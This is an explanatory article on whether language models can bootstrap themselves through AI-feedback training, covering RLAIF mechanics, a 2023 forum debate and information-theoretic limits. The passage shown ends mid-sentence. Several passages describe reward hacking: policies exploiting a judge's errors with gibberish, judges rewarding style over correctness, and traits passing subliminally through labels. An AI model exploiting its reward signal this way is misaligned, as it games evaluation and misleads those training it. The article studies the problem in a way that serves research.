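# Can a language model improve itself using only AI feedback?

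## Training on AI feedback, and the argument that it cannot bootstrap a model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains one language model on the preferences of another. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they chose. In RLAIF, a language model compares the answers instead. The model being trained is called the policy, or student, and the model that compares its answers is called the judge. The judge can be a larger system, a frozen copy of the policy, or the policy itself.

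Human labels are expensive and slow to collect, which gave developers a reason to switch to AI feedback. If the loop doesn't need people, developers could also leave it running and hope that the policy becomes better than its judge, and then better still. This is usually called a bootstrap, meaning a training loop in which a model keeps improving with no help from outside the models in the loop. Researchers disagree about whether language models can do this. A well-known argument that they can't appeared in a forum comment in December 2023, and it is easier to follow once you know how the training works.

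### How the training works

A language model begins as a neural network with random parameters, and its output at that point is noise. Pretraining comes first. Engineers collect a corpus of trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. In the notation of Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of the field, the model $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ maximises

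$$J_{\text{pre}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t=1}^{|x|}\log \pi_\theta(x^t\mid x^{<t})\right]$$

where $x$ is a text from the corpus and $x^t$ its token at position $t$. Within a text every token carries the same weight, whatever its quality. Most of what the model knows about the world enters here, because people wrote the corpus and wrote it about the world. The result is a model that continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so developers usually add supervised fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on instructions paired with good responses.

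RLAIF normally starts from there. The policy receives a prompt $x$ and writes two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The judge receives the prompt, both responses and a description of what counts as better, and it picks one response. Engineers can instead use the probabilities that the judge assigns to the answers "first" and "second" as a graded label. Language models often favour a response because of the order in which the two appear, so careful engineers run the judge twice, with the order swapped, and average the results.

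A pile of choices does not yet give training a number to maximise. The standard remedy is a reward model, a network that assigns each response a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects the scores with the choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

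If two responses have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to pick either. If one leads by 1, the judge picks it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2, about 88%. Engineers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the response that the judge chose and $y_l$ is the one it rejected. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change the predicted choices. The reward model therefore ranks the responses to a prompt without setting any absolute standard for them.

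Some developers skip this step and use the judge's score for a response, say from 1 to 10, directly as the reward. This requires running the judge on every response during training. Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

With a reward in hand, reinforcement learning updates the policy. Wang and colleagues write the objective as

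$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],\qquad \beta\ge 0$$

The objective is the average reward of the policy's responses minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the probability of each response according to its score minus the penalty. The reward is a proxy for a response's true quality, and the two can differ.

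For a given reward function, the policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Optimal training therefore reweights the responses that the reference model could already write. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, which the reference model writes 10% and 90% of the time, and the rarer one scores 2 points higher. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy writes the rarer response 45% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it writes that response almost every time. A response that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its score.

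In RLAIF, the policy generates the text it trains on and the judge determines how much weight that text gets, whereas pretraining uses outside text and weights every token equally. RLAIF also differs from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or a program passes its tests. These checks provide an external signal, meaning information about correctness that does not come from the models in the loop. A model that improves by training on them therefore does not show that AI feedback alone is enough.

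RLAIF goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, which used AI feedback to make a model harmless but relied on human input throughout. The model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers according to a written list of principles, the "constitution", and learned from the rewrites. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on comparisons that an AI judge made under the same principles. People wrote the principles and many of the hostile prompts. The starting model had already gone through RLHF for helpfulness, and the reward model learned from human labels on helpfulness as well as the judge's labels on harmlessness.

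Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, took the preference labels from an off-the-shelf language model. Their method performed comparably to RLHF on summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. This showed that the method works in practice, at least for those tasks. It left open whether a model can use AI feedback to improve itself without limit, which would require much more than matching human raters on a summary.

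### Three schemes under one name

Discussions of bootstrapping with AI feedback tend to run together three set-ups that have little in common beyond the judge.

In the from-scratch scheme, the student model starts with random parameters and does not train on a text corpus. An existing language model ranks the student's outputs, and the student must learn everything, including English, from those rankings.

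The fixed-judge scheme is ordinary RLAIF. The judge stays the same throughout, and the policy brings its own knowledge from pretraining. Lee and colleagues found that a policy could outperform its supervised fine-tuned baseline even when the judge was no larger than the policy, and they describe the result as a step towards "self-improvement". This comparison does not show whether the policy also surpassed the judge's best performance.

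In the self-judging scheme, the policy rates its own responses, trains on the ratings, and then rates the next batch with its new parameters. The scheme is appealing because the policy's judgement might improve along with its writing, but the two might also get worse together.

An argument that one of these schemes cannot work may not apply to the others. The argument below was first made against the from-scratch scheme, and its author then extended parts of it to the rest.

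### gwern's argument

The exchange began with *Planning in LLMs* (2023), a post by a user named jco dated 4 December 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI (LessWrong, 2023). Jco had reread the papers on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo and its successors for ideas that might apply to training language models. AlphaGo first learned from records of expert games, while AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself. Jco asked whether a language model could likewise learn from scratch. Human raters could not train it, jco argued, because an untrained model would produce strings of random tokens that they could not rank. Jco suggested that a judge model might be able to rank them. If it could not, training might begin with very short contexts and lengthen them as the student model became more coherent.

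gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for long essays on AI and statistics, began the reply by dismissing the gibberish problem, arguing that language models handle nonsense surprisingly well, so a judge could probably rank it. jco later tested this on a very small scale, drawing three strings of ten random tokens from the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and asking ChatGPT to order them by coherence. ChatGPT at first refused, saying that all three were incoherent. When pressed, it gave three rankings, two of which matched jco's own. Three strings can be ordered in only six ways, so the trial proves little, but it gives no reason to think that the scheme fails at the first step.

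Gwern's objection began with a question to ask of any bootstrap: ["where does improvement come from?"] The two possible sources are more data and computation used to draw out what the model already knows implicitly. AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo Zero, has a source of improvement because it can search a simulator that contains the whole game. Gwern argued that from-scratch RLAIF has trouble with both sources.

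The first part of the argument concerns data. The student learns only from an existing model, so the loop adds no information about the world that this model lacked. The student's samples are new text, but no one has checked them against anything. An example that gwern had used the year before, about a model trained on model-written translations, illustrates this limit. The grammatical gender of French nouns is arbitrary, so a model that picked up no hint of it in its original training cannot work it out by reasoning, and neither can a student that learns from that model's preferences.

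Extra computation might still make the scheme work, because a model can improve a good deal without new facts. It can reason through a problem at length, reach a better answer than its first guess, and then train on that answer so that it can give it immediately next time. This is called amortising compute, because the model no longer has to repeat the work. But the judge in from-scratch RLAIF only picks one string over another, and writes no long solution for the student to shorten. gwern could not see what slow process the student would be compressing, but raised this only as a doubt. This is the weakest premise in the argument, and jco challenged it.

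The remaining premise is that optimisation pressure leads a model to exploit its judge's mistakes. A judge will give high marks to some meaningless strings, and training moves the model towards whatever earns high marks, whether or not it makes sense. Developers had already seen this in RLHF, where a policy trained hard enough against a reward model learns to exploit it. Gwern predicted that a student with no prior grasp of language would move towards "some extremely-specific gibberish attack on the teacher".

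jco found this plausible and added a reason from counting. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so even ten tokens allow some $10^{47}$ strings, and jco supposed that far more paths lead to fooling the judge than to a robust understanding of language. The precautions of RLHF might help, jco thought. The objective above suggests why they help less here than usual. The KL penalty protects an ordinary policy because it holds the policy near a pretrained reference model that writes sensible text. A from-scratch student's reference model is a random network, and staying near it means staying near noise.

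From these premises, gwern concluded that the student would exploit the judge and undergo mode collapse, in which its outputs concentrate on a few responses. It would therefore learn almost nothing of the variety of text that the judge has learned. It also would not become superhuman in any sense, because the judge contains no equivalent of the game tree in Go.

The premises are not equally well supported. The one about data is close to true by definition for any closed loop, but it limits the facts a student can hold and does not determine how well the student uses them. It also applies differently in the fixed-judge scheme, where the policy has its own pretraining and may contain information that the judge lacks. The premise about exploitation is a prediction about training, which gwern supported by analogy with RLHF and did not test by experiment. The most pessimistic part of the conclusion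 depends on this premise, because without exploitation a student might at least approach its judge.

### The replies

The commenter faul_sname accepted that amortising compute yields only a bounded improvement, but argued that the bound need not be low, using error correction as an example. Language models at the time were bad at noticing and repairing mistakes in their own reasoning, but faul_sname thought they could do every step of a cycle that would train the skill. Given a valid chain of reasoning, a model describes a mistake that someone might make in it, and then writes a version that contains the mistake. It looks for the first error in the flawed version and tries to recover. It then uses the correct chain to check whether the recovery worked, and decides whether to include the attempt in the next training set. According to faul_sname, the cycle should help for as long as recognising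 a good output is easier than producing one. Later work measures this difference as the generation-verification gap.

This answers the doubt about computation. Checking is easier than attempting the recovery because the checker has the correct chain and the model attempting the recovery does not. The cycle needs a stock of valid chains to begin with, and whoever supplies them supplies information. If the model writes them itself, its own errors are included from the start. faul_sname did not offer the cycle as a defence of the from-scratch scheme, and said that a model must already be able to tell good outputs from bad and sometimes produce good ones, so there would be no "ChatGPT-Zero".

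jco was less ready to give that up. Learning from scratch had worked for humans, after all, over billions of years of genetic evolution and thousands of years of culture, so a language model might manage it with many orders of magnitude more compute and some better algorithms. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because evolution had an environment that killed the failures, and this is an external signal of the plainest kind. faul_sname then narrowed the claim: what could not work was a process with no human data anywhere, not even in the pretraining of the judge. jco agreed, at least if the product was to be of any use to people. A random student under a pretrained judge remained in dispute.

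jco proposed that search supplies the missing computation. Every text is a path through a tree of possible next tokens. If the judge can tell coherent paths from incoherent ones, a reward model can learn to predict its verdicts, and training the student on those predictions compresses the search. jco conceded that the student would gain no knowledge that the judge lacked, but it might reach that knowledge with less context, needing 64 tokens where another model needs 256. gwern answered that developers already train models directly on the results of longer reasoning, so adding preferences and a random student makes the process more complex with no obvious benefit.

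jco also pointed to Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system. Its second version had produced 80% of the training data for its third, which looks like a model raising its own successor. But the second version was transcribing real recordings, gwern replied, so the third learned partly from data about the world and partly from the compute that its predecessor had spent on that data. Nobody would have Whisper make up text with no audio behind it, train a fourth version on the result, carry on to a seventh, and expect the seventh to be wildly better. The case shows how easily an outside source can hide in what looks like a closed loop.

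faul_sname's condition about recognition had come up on the same forum a year and a half earlier. On 27 May 2022 harsimony (2022), in *Bootstrapping Language Models*, imagined a model that writes prompts for short stories, writes the stories, trains on the best of them and repeats. The quality of the filter would set the upper bound: once the filter cannot tell a very good story from an extremely good one, improvement stops. Replace the filter with a judge and this is a ceiling on RLAIF.

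gwern thought the filter a narrow way to look at the matter, since some methods improve a model with hardly any filter at all. A model can answer each question twenty times, take the majority answer as correct, and train on it. No information has come in, yet the model gets better, because the vote strengthens tendencies that were already right more often than wrong. It is "a trick that only works once", apart from some tidying up in further rounds. harsimony held on to the filter and extended it to games. A Go player who faces only random moves soon wins every game and learns nothing more, and a beginner who loses every game to a master learns nothing either, so a useful opponent has to separate slightly better play from slightly worse. That depends on what the learner attends to, gwern objected. The results of those lost games are uninformative, but the master's moves are not: each game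 shows the best move in about 80 positions. A judge that returns only a preference is giving the result and keeping the moves to itself.

By December 2023 gwern agreed with faul_sname that the gains from such methods are real and are part of why language models work as well as they do, but argued that they run out. In gwern's experience of the field, self-distillation and fine-tuning gave two or three useful rounds, after which a model stopped improving or began to degenerate on its own outputs. The comment cites no experiments for that figure, and it describes the methods of its time. It does explain why the gains might stop, and the explanation applies most strongly to models that judge their own outputs. Such a model learns to write only the outputs it rates as better, and after a few rounds it rates them all as equally good, so it can learn nothing more from the ratings. On this view,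 RLHF and self-distillation make a model more specialised but not more capable, because they raise the probability of outputs it could already produce. The best policy under the KL-penalised objective likewise only reweights such outputs. Gwern concluded that the loop lacks active selection of new data, and the remedy proposed in the same thread was to let the model ask people its most consequential open questions.

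## What information a judge's preferences can carry

gwern's premise about data was that a student trained only on a judge's preferences learns nothing about the world that the judge did not already contain. Information theory has a theorem to this effect, the data processing inequality. The theorem itself is beyond dispute. People disagree about whether a given training loop meets its conditions, and about whether the quantity it limits is the one that decides how good a model can get.

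### The data processing inequality

The entropy $H(X)$ measures how uncertain a quantity $X$ is, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, while a toss of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict. The mutual information $I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$ is how much learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$, on average. It is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

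In the from-scratch scheme, let $W$ stand for the facts about the world, $J$ for the judge, $L$ for its preference labels and $Z$ for the trained student. The world shaped the judge through its training text, the judge produces the labels, and the labels shape the student:

$$W\to J\to L\to Z$$

Each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it, which makes the sequence a Markov chain. For any such chain,

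$$I(W;Z)\le I(W;L)\le I(W;J).$$

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof, which starts by splitting the information that labels and student hold together in two ways:

$$I(W;L)+I(W;Z\mid L)=I(W;Z)+I(W;L\mid Z)$$

The student $Z$ depends on the world $W$ only through the labels $L$, so $I(W;Z\mid L)=0$. The chain rule then gives $I(W;L)=I(W;Z)+I(W;L\mid Z)$. Since $I(W;L\mid Z)$ cannot be negative, $I(W;Z)\le I(W;L)$. Similarly, the labels depend on the world only through the judge, so they cannot carry more information about the world than the judge has.

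Suppose each of 1,000 French nouns is equally likely to be masculine or feminine, and the judge learned the gender of 800 of them in pretraining but nothing about the other 200. Then $I(W;J)$ is 800 bits, and no number of labels can give the student more. Judge and student can still guess the other 200 and get about half of them right, so both could score about 90% on a test. The inequality limits a model's information, which is only loosely related to its test score.

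The main assumption is that the student gets information about the world only through the judge's labels. The student therefore has to start from random parameters, and the strings it writes can depend only on random numbers and the labels it has received so far. Random sampling does not break the bound because, as Li and colleagues point out, it gives the judge a variety of outputs to choose from but adds no information about the world. A less obvious assumption is built into mutual information, which counts everything an observer could work out with unlimited time. This assumption matters most for AlphaZero, discussed below.

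### Knowledge that does not come from the judge

Ordinary RLAIF does not fit the chain, because the policy brings knowledge from its own pretraining and people usually write the prompts. Write $Z_0$ for the policy before this stage, $Z_1$ for the policy after it and $P$ for the prompts. The bound becomes

$$I(W;Z_1)\le I(W;J,Z_0,P)=I(W;J)+I(W;Z_0\mid J)+I(W;P\mid J,Z_0).$$

The middle term on the right is the information that the policy has and the judge lacks. The last term is the information that the prompts add to both. In the example of the French nouns, suppose that the policy also has the genders of 800 nouns, 700 of which the judge has too. Together they have the genders of 900 nouns. No theorem prevents the trained policy from ending up with all 900, which is 100 more than the judge has. But training may not produce this result, because a judge with no information about those 100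 nouns will reward mistakes in their gender as readily as correct uses.

Prompts can add facts that neither the judge nor the policy had. For example, a French prompt that mentions *la table* shows that the noun is feminine. A judge that never learned this can infer it from the prompt and prefer a response that also uses *la*. Training on that preference then passes the fact on to the policy. Written principles for the judge, like Anthropic's constitution, add information in the same way.

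Li and colleagues turn the bound into a criterion for loops that run over many rounds. If $Z_t$ is the policy after round $t$, and $F$ is a feedback signal that the policy does not itself determine, then

$$I(W;Z_{t+1})\le I(W;Z_t)+I(W;F\mid Z_t).$$

They call a loop information-open if the signal adds information about the task that the loop does not already have, and information-closed otherwise. They count frozen judges among the signals that can open a loop, along with program tests and proof checkers, because a frozen judge does not drift with the policy. But a frozen judge contains a fixed amount of information. Every later policy is derived from the same judge, starting policy and prompts, so $I(W;J,Z_0,P)$ remains the upper limit however many rounds training runs. If the judge is a frozen copy of the policy, it adds nothing to $Z_0$ and can at most restore what the policy has lost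 during training.

### How many bits a label holds

The inequality limits how much the student can learn in total, and the labels limit how fast it can learn. A hard label records only which of two responses won, so it carries at most 1 bit. A million labels therefore carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to $\log_2 50{,}000\approx 15.6$ bits, so about 64,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, can carry as much as a million labels.

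Both figures are upper bounds. A label carries a full bit only when the student could not have predicted it and the judge applies its preferences consistently. If the student could predict the choice nine times in ten, the label carries 0.47 bits. If the student could not predict the choice but the judge gives the wrong answer at random one time in ten, the label carries 0.53 bits. Tokens also carry less than their maximum, because many words are easy to guess from the words before them.

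The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{13}$ training tokens, or about 3 bits of model capacity per token. These are rough estimates made outside OpenAI. At 1 bit per label, filling the same capacity would take about 30 trillion comparisons, and for each one the student would have to write two responses and the judge would have to read both.

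Richer feedback can carry more than the 1 bit in a choice between two responses. A score from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.3 bits. A full ranking of eight responses carries up to $\log_2 8!\approx 15.3$ bits, nearly as much as a token, but the student has to write eight responses to get it. A soft label, which records the judge's probability for its choice, carries about 10 bits if engineers keep three decimal places, though the later decimals may reflect little more than the judge's quirks.

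Distillation gives the student far more information than hard labels do. In its fullest form, it shows the student the probability that the larger model assigns to every possible next token, at every position in a text. Stored at 16 bits each, the 50,000 probabilities for a single position take up 100 kilobytes, almost as much as a million hard labels. Most of this is redundant, because nearly all the probabilities are close to zero. Even so, *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training models for long reasoning tasks, reports that distillation methods match reinforcement learning from a single final reward in 10 to 100 times fewer training steps. It attributes this to the amount of feedback, which grows with the length of the text under distillation but stays fixed under a single reward. The data processing inequality still applies, so the student cannot learn a fact that the larger model lacks, but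 it can learn the rest faster.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning can work even when each label carries little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) opens with the puzzle of why it works when a model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens and learn only whether it succeeded. After training on expert games, one of AlphaGo's networks played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which is at most 1 bit per game. According to *Planning in LLMs*, this network won 85% of its games without any search against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

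Part of the explanation is that a pretrained network can already produce good and bad moves, so the reward only has to tell them apart. Li and colleagues make a similar point with a prompt that has $M$ equally acceptable answers. A verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" carries one bit, all of it relevant. A model that learns to imitate one reference answer must also learn which of the $M$ it is, which takes up to $\log_2 M$ further bits, or 10 bits if there are 1,024 acceptable answers. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) puts the useful information from $k$ responses with pass-or-fail rewards at no more than $k$ bits per prompt, but adds that the reward cleanly separates this information from the noise in the responses.

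Li and colleagues regard the extra bits that imitation provides as waste, which is fair for a policy that can already write acceptable answers. But a random student has never produced an acceptable answer, and those bits would give it an example.

The number of bits in a judge's labels also doesn't determine what those bits are about. Li and colleagues trained a judge on correct and incorrect solutions. By accident, all the correct ones came from Gemini, Google's model family, which wrote at length, and all the incorrect ones came from MiMo, Xiaomi's, which was terse. The judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test set stopped improving, and the problem went away once they rebalanced the sources. Labels can even carry traits that have no connection with quality. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz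 and colleagues, 2026) found that one-bit labels on number sequences can shift a student's preferences towards its judge's favourite animal. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found a similar transfer through a judge's scores in 17 of 48 settings.

A judge that makes random errors can still provide a useful training signal. Li and colleagues had a judge check 1,000 responses against lists of requirements, 16 times each. All 16 runs agreed on every requirement for only 24% of the responses, yet reinforcement learning with this judge produced a policy that generalised well. They attribute this to random errors cancelling out over many labels, whereas a consistent bias adds up.

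### Starting from random strings

This problem is worst for a student with random parameters. Suppose that at any point in a sensible text, about 100 of the 50,000 tokens would make an acceptable next word. The chance that a random string of ten tokens makes sense is then $(1/500)^9$, or about 1 in $2\times10^{24}$. A student that wrote a billion strings a second would take about 60 million years to produce one that did. A judge that could only pass or fail each string would fail them all, so its verdicts would carry no information.

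Comparisons avoid that problem, because the judge always picks one of the two strings. But only about one random string in 56 contains any sensible pair of neighbouring tokens. In most early comparisons, therefore, neither string is better as language, and the judge's choice depends on accidents, such as a fragment that looks like a familiar word. When one string does contain a sensible pair, the label applies to the whole string and does not show which of its nine pairs led the judge to prefer it. Ordinary text, by contrast, gives the student an acceptable next token at every position.

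The essay *bits per sample* defines the efficiency of training as the number of samples per unit of computation times the number of bits per sample, and argues that reinforcement learning falls behind on both. jco's idea of starting with very short contexts would increase the bits per sample, because a string of two tokens contains only one pair to judge, and one string in 500 makes sense. There would still be 2.5 billion possible pairs, so the student would have to generalise from those it had tried.

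The closest precedent is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator produces samples and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns from the discriminator's outputs. In the discussion under *Planning in LLMs*, jco pointed to several attempts to train text generators this way, including one from DeepMind that started from scratch. gwern replied that people had repeatedly tried GANs on sequences without success, possibly because the experiments were tiny and reinforcement learning is inefficient. Image GANs had also looked hopeless until someone trained them at scale. gwern suspected that ordinary next-token training is too efficient to compete with, and that adversarial training might be more useful as a later stage, to improve a model that can already write.

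This is one practitioner's impression of the field, not a measurement. The comparison also makes the from-scratch scheme look better than it is, because a GAN's discriminator trains on real text and keeps learning as the generator improves, while the judge in RLAIF usually does neither. Nobody in the thread cited an experiment in which a randomly initialized student learned language from a language model's preferences. The arithmetic suggests that such a student would learn extremely slowly, but it doesn't prove that it would learn nothing.

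### When computation acts as data

AlphaZero is the strongest counterexample to treating the data processing inequality as decisive. It began with random parameters and the rules of chess, Go or shogi, saw no human games, and became stronger than any human player. The rules fit on a few pages and determine every possible position and result. An observer who knew them and had unlimited time could work out the rest, so by Shannon's measure AlphaZero's games added no new information.

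The program improved through search. From the current position, it repeatedly follows promising moves down the tree of possible continuations, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. At each new position, the network estimates which moves are worth trying and which player is likely to win, and the program updates its estimate of every move along the path. After many repetitions, the program chooses a better move than the network's initial choice. The network then trains on the outcome of the search and the final result of the game, so the next search starts with a better network.

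gwern's description is that in this special case computation and data are the same thing. To find out what happens after a certain sacrifice, you could set up a real board and film a game, but the simulator gives the same answer. Each new part of the game tree that the program explores is therefore as good as an observation.

This works because the simulator is correct. MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero, searches with a learned model of the game, which may lack a rule. More search would then produce confident conclusions that may not hold in the real game. gwern's remedy is to have the system play real games occasionally and correct the model where it was wrong. A judge in RLAIF resembles a learned model without the real games. It may be a good guide to what people value in an answer, but nothing in the loop corrects its errors.

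### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that the puzzle about AlphaZero comes from assuming an observer with unlimited computation. Their alternative considers only programs that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time budget $T$. Among these they take the program that gives the shortest description overall:

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]\Big\}$$

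Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to write down the data with the program's help. The epiplexity of the data, $S_T(X)=|P^*|$, is the length of the best program, and it measures the structure that an observer with this budget can learn. The time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, measures what remains unpredictable to that observer. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either, because a short program predicts it perfectly. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than one that assigns equal odds.

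By these measures, a deterministic computation can create information. For example, a secure pseudorandom generator can stretch a seed of 128 random bits into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is still 128 bits, because the seed determines the output. But an observer with a realistic amount of computing time cannot distinguish the output from a million coin tosses, so for that observer its entropy is close to a million bits. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this, on the standard assumption that secure generators exist. However, the information in their theorem is random, so it contains nothing to learn.

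The evidence about structure comes from experiments with elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and its two neighbours' states. Three of the 256 possible rules were run for 48 steps on a grid of 64 cells, and language models were trained to predict the result from the random starting row. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly because there was little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the result from noise. Under rule 54, they kept improving as they received more computation, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally simple and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced data from which a model could learn a lot.

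The same team trained models on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. A model that sees the moves first can follow them to work out the position, while a model that sees the position first has to infer the moves that led to it. The position-first format was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity, so models trained on it learned more structure from the same games.

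The easiest way to estimate epiplexity is to measure the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss, but Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this is not rigorous. Their more careful method usually gives figures several times lower, although the two methods mostly agree on which data have more epiplexity. High epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular task. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, using models of 124 million parameters, each trained on one of five kinds of text. Epiplexity correlated with average performance on seven other tasks at $r=0.88$, with a p-value of 0.05, which is suggestive for a sample of five.

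A further experiment by Su and colleagues comes closer to a bootstrap. They rewarded a text generator for raising the epiplexity of a second model's training data, with no outside check on the text, and report that the second model's average score improved on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The models were small and the starting checkpoint was already pretrained, so the result is little guide to how far such a loop could go. Still, someone reasoning simply from the inequality would not have expected this gain.

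gwern asked which slow process the student would be compressing. In a preference loop, the idea of epiplexity suggests that it could be the judge's reasoning. If a judge reasons for thousands of tokens before it chooses, its choice depends on a computation that the policy could not do in a single step, so the label can be informative to the policy even if both models contain the same facts. The label would still carry only 1 bit of the result. Finzi and colleagues did not measure this case.

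### Closed loops

Li and colleagues are much more pessimistic about loops without an external signal. If a policy trains only on data it generates, each version depends on the world only through the previous one, so its information about the task can stay the same or fall but cannot rise. They predict collapse. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) has a related result for its own measure, which shrinks in a closed loop whose updates keep getting smaller and can recover once outside data arrives.

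Li and colleagues describe a judge that had to infer from a conversation what the user wanted and then decide whether a response complied. They trained it repeatedly on its own earlier outputs. It accepted fewer responses each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the responses had not changed. The inequality does not predict this closed-loop failure, because it allows information to stay constant and gives no reason why the judge should become stricter rather than more lenient. The rest of the explanation has to come from losses due to finite samples and imperfect optimisation, and the size of those losses has to be measured.

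The criterion also has trouble with the successes that Li and colleagues cite. A proof checker's verdict follows from the axioms and the proof, so it adds zero bits for an observer with unlimited time, and a loop built around the checker would count as closed. Li and colleagues count it as open, which is sensible only because real models need computation to work out the verdict. The criterion therefore has to assume an observer with limited computation, as it must for AlphaZero.

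Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, reaches a similar position. In an earlier version of the paper, Zenil claimed to prove that self-training inevitably degrades a model, and presented a symbolic search method as escaping the data processing inequality. Zenil has since withdrawn the claim of escape and now makes a narrower argument. If a new model $R$ trains to imitate samples from its predecessor $Q$, its expected loss is $H(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)$. Training can reduce only the KL term, which is smallest when $R$ is an exact copy of $Q$. Any improvement must therefore come from an objective other than self-imitation. RLAIF has such an objective, the judge's preferences, so this argument does not rule it out. Whether RLAIF improves the model then depends on whether those preferences favor better outputs.

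The revised paper also gives an example of computation revealing information without creating any. A list has 1,024 positions, one of which contains a 1. The list fully determines the location of the 1, which amounts to 10 bits of information. Inspecting 256 positions yields 2.8 bits on average, inspecting 512 yields 5.5, and inspecting all of them yields the full 10. The inequality holds in every case, but it sets the same 10-bit ceiling each time, so it can't be used to distinguish a good search method from a bad one.

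The share of outside information in the training data can fall over time, as long as it doesn't fall too quickly. In Zenil's simplest setup, each round mixes some real data into the current model's distribution. If the share of real data falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the model's initial error shrinks towards zero, with only 1% left after 99 rounds. If the share falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the error remains however many rounds follow.

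Finzi and colleagues treat AlphaZero as a closed system that creates information by computing, which explains how information kept growing during training although the rules never changed. Zenil does not regard self-play as a closed loop, because the rules and the winning condition stay fixed outside the player. On this account, the growth was an improvement because the rules decided who had won and the player could not change them. Zenil adds that a fixed score defines a bounded task, and that the harder problem is a system whose evaluator also has to improve.

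The inequality therefore rules out only learning facts of which neither the models nor the prompts contain any trace, such as the result of an experiment that nobody has described to them. The models could still work out new results from what they already contain, such as a proof, a better plan or a contradiction between two things they have read. A judge's value in such cases depends on whether its preferences favour the right result when the policy happens to produce it.

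## Recognising a better answer than one can write

gwern doubted that from-scratch RLAIF compresses any useful computation, because the judge only picks one string over another. There is a candidate for the missing computation, though. Suppose a policy writes fifty answers to a question and a judge picks the best. This takes fifty times as much writing as a single answer, plus the judging, and a policy that learns to write the chosen answer at its first attempt has compressed all of that work. The policy gains only if the judge can recognise a better answer than the policy usually writes. faul_sname had named this as the condition for the whole scheme, and later work has measured how far language models meet it.

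### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure what a judge's scores are worth before any training takes place. Let $u(x,y)$ be the true quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $J(\pi)$ be the average quality of the policy's responses. The judge $g$ gives each response a score $s_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight of zero or more. Reweighting the policy's responses gives a new distribution:

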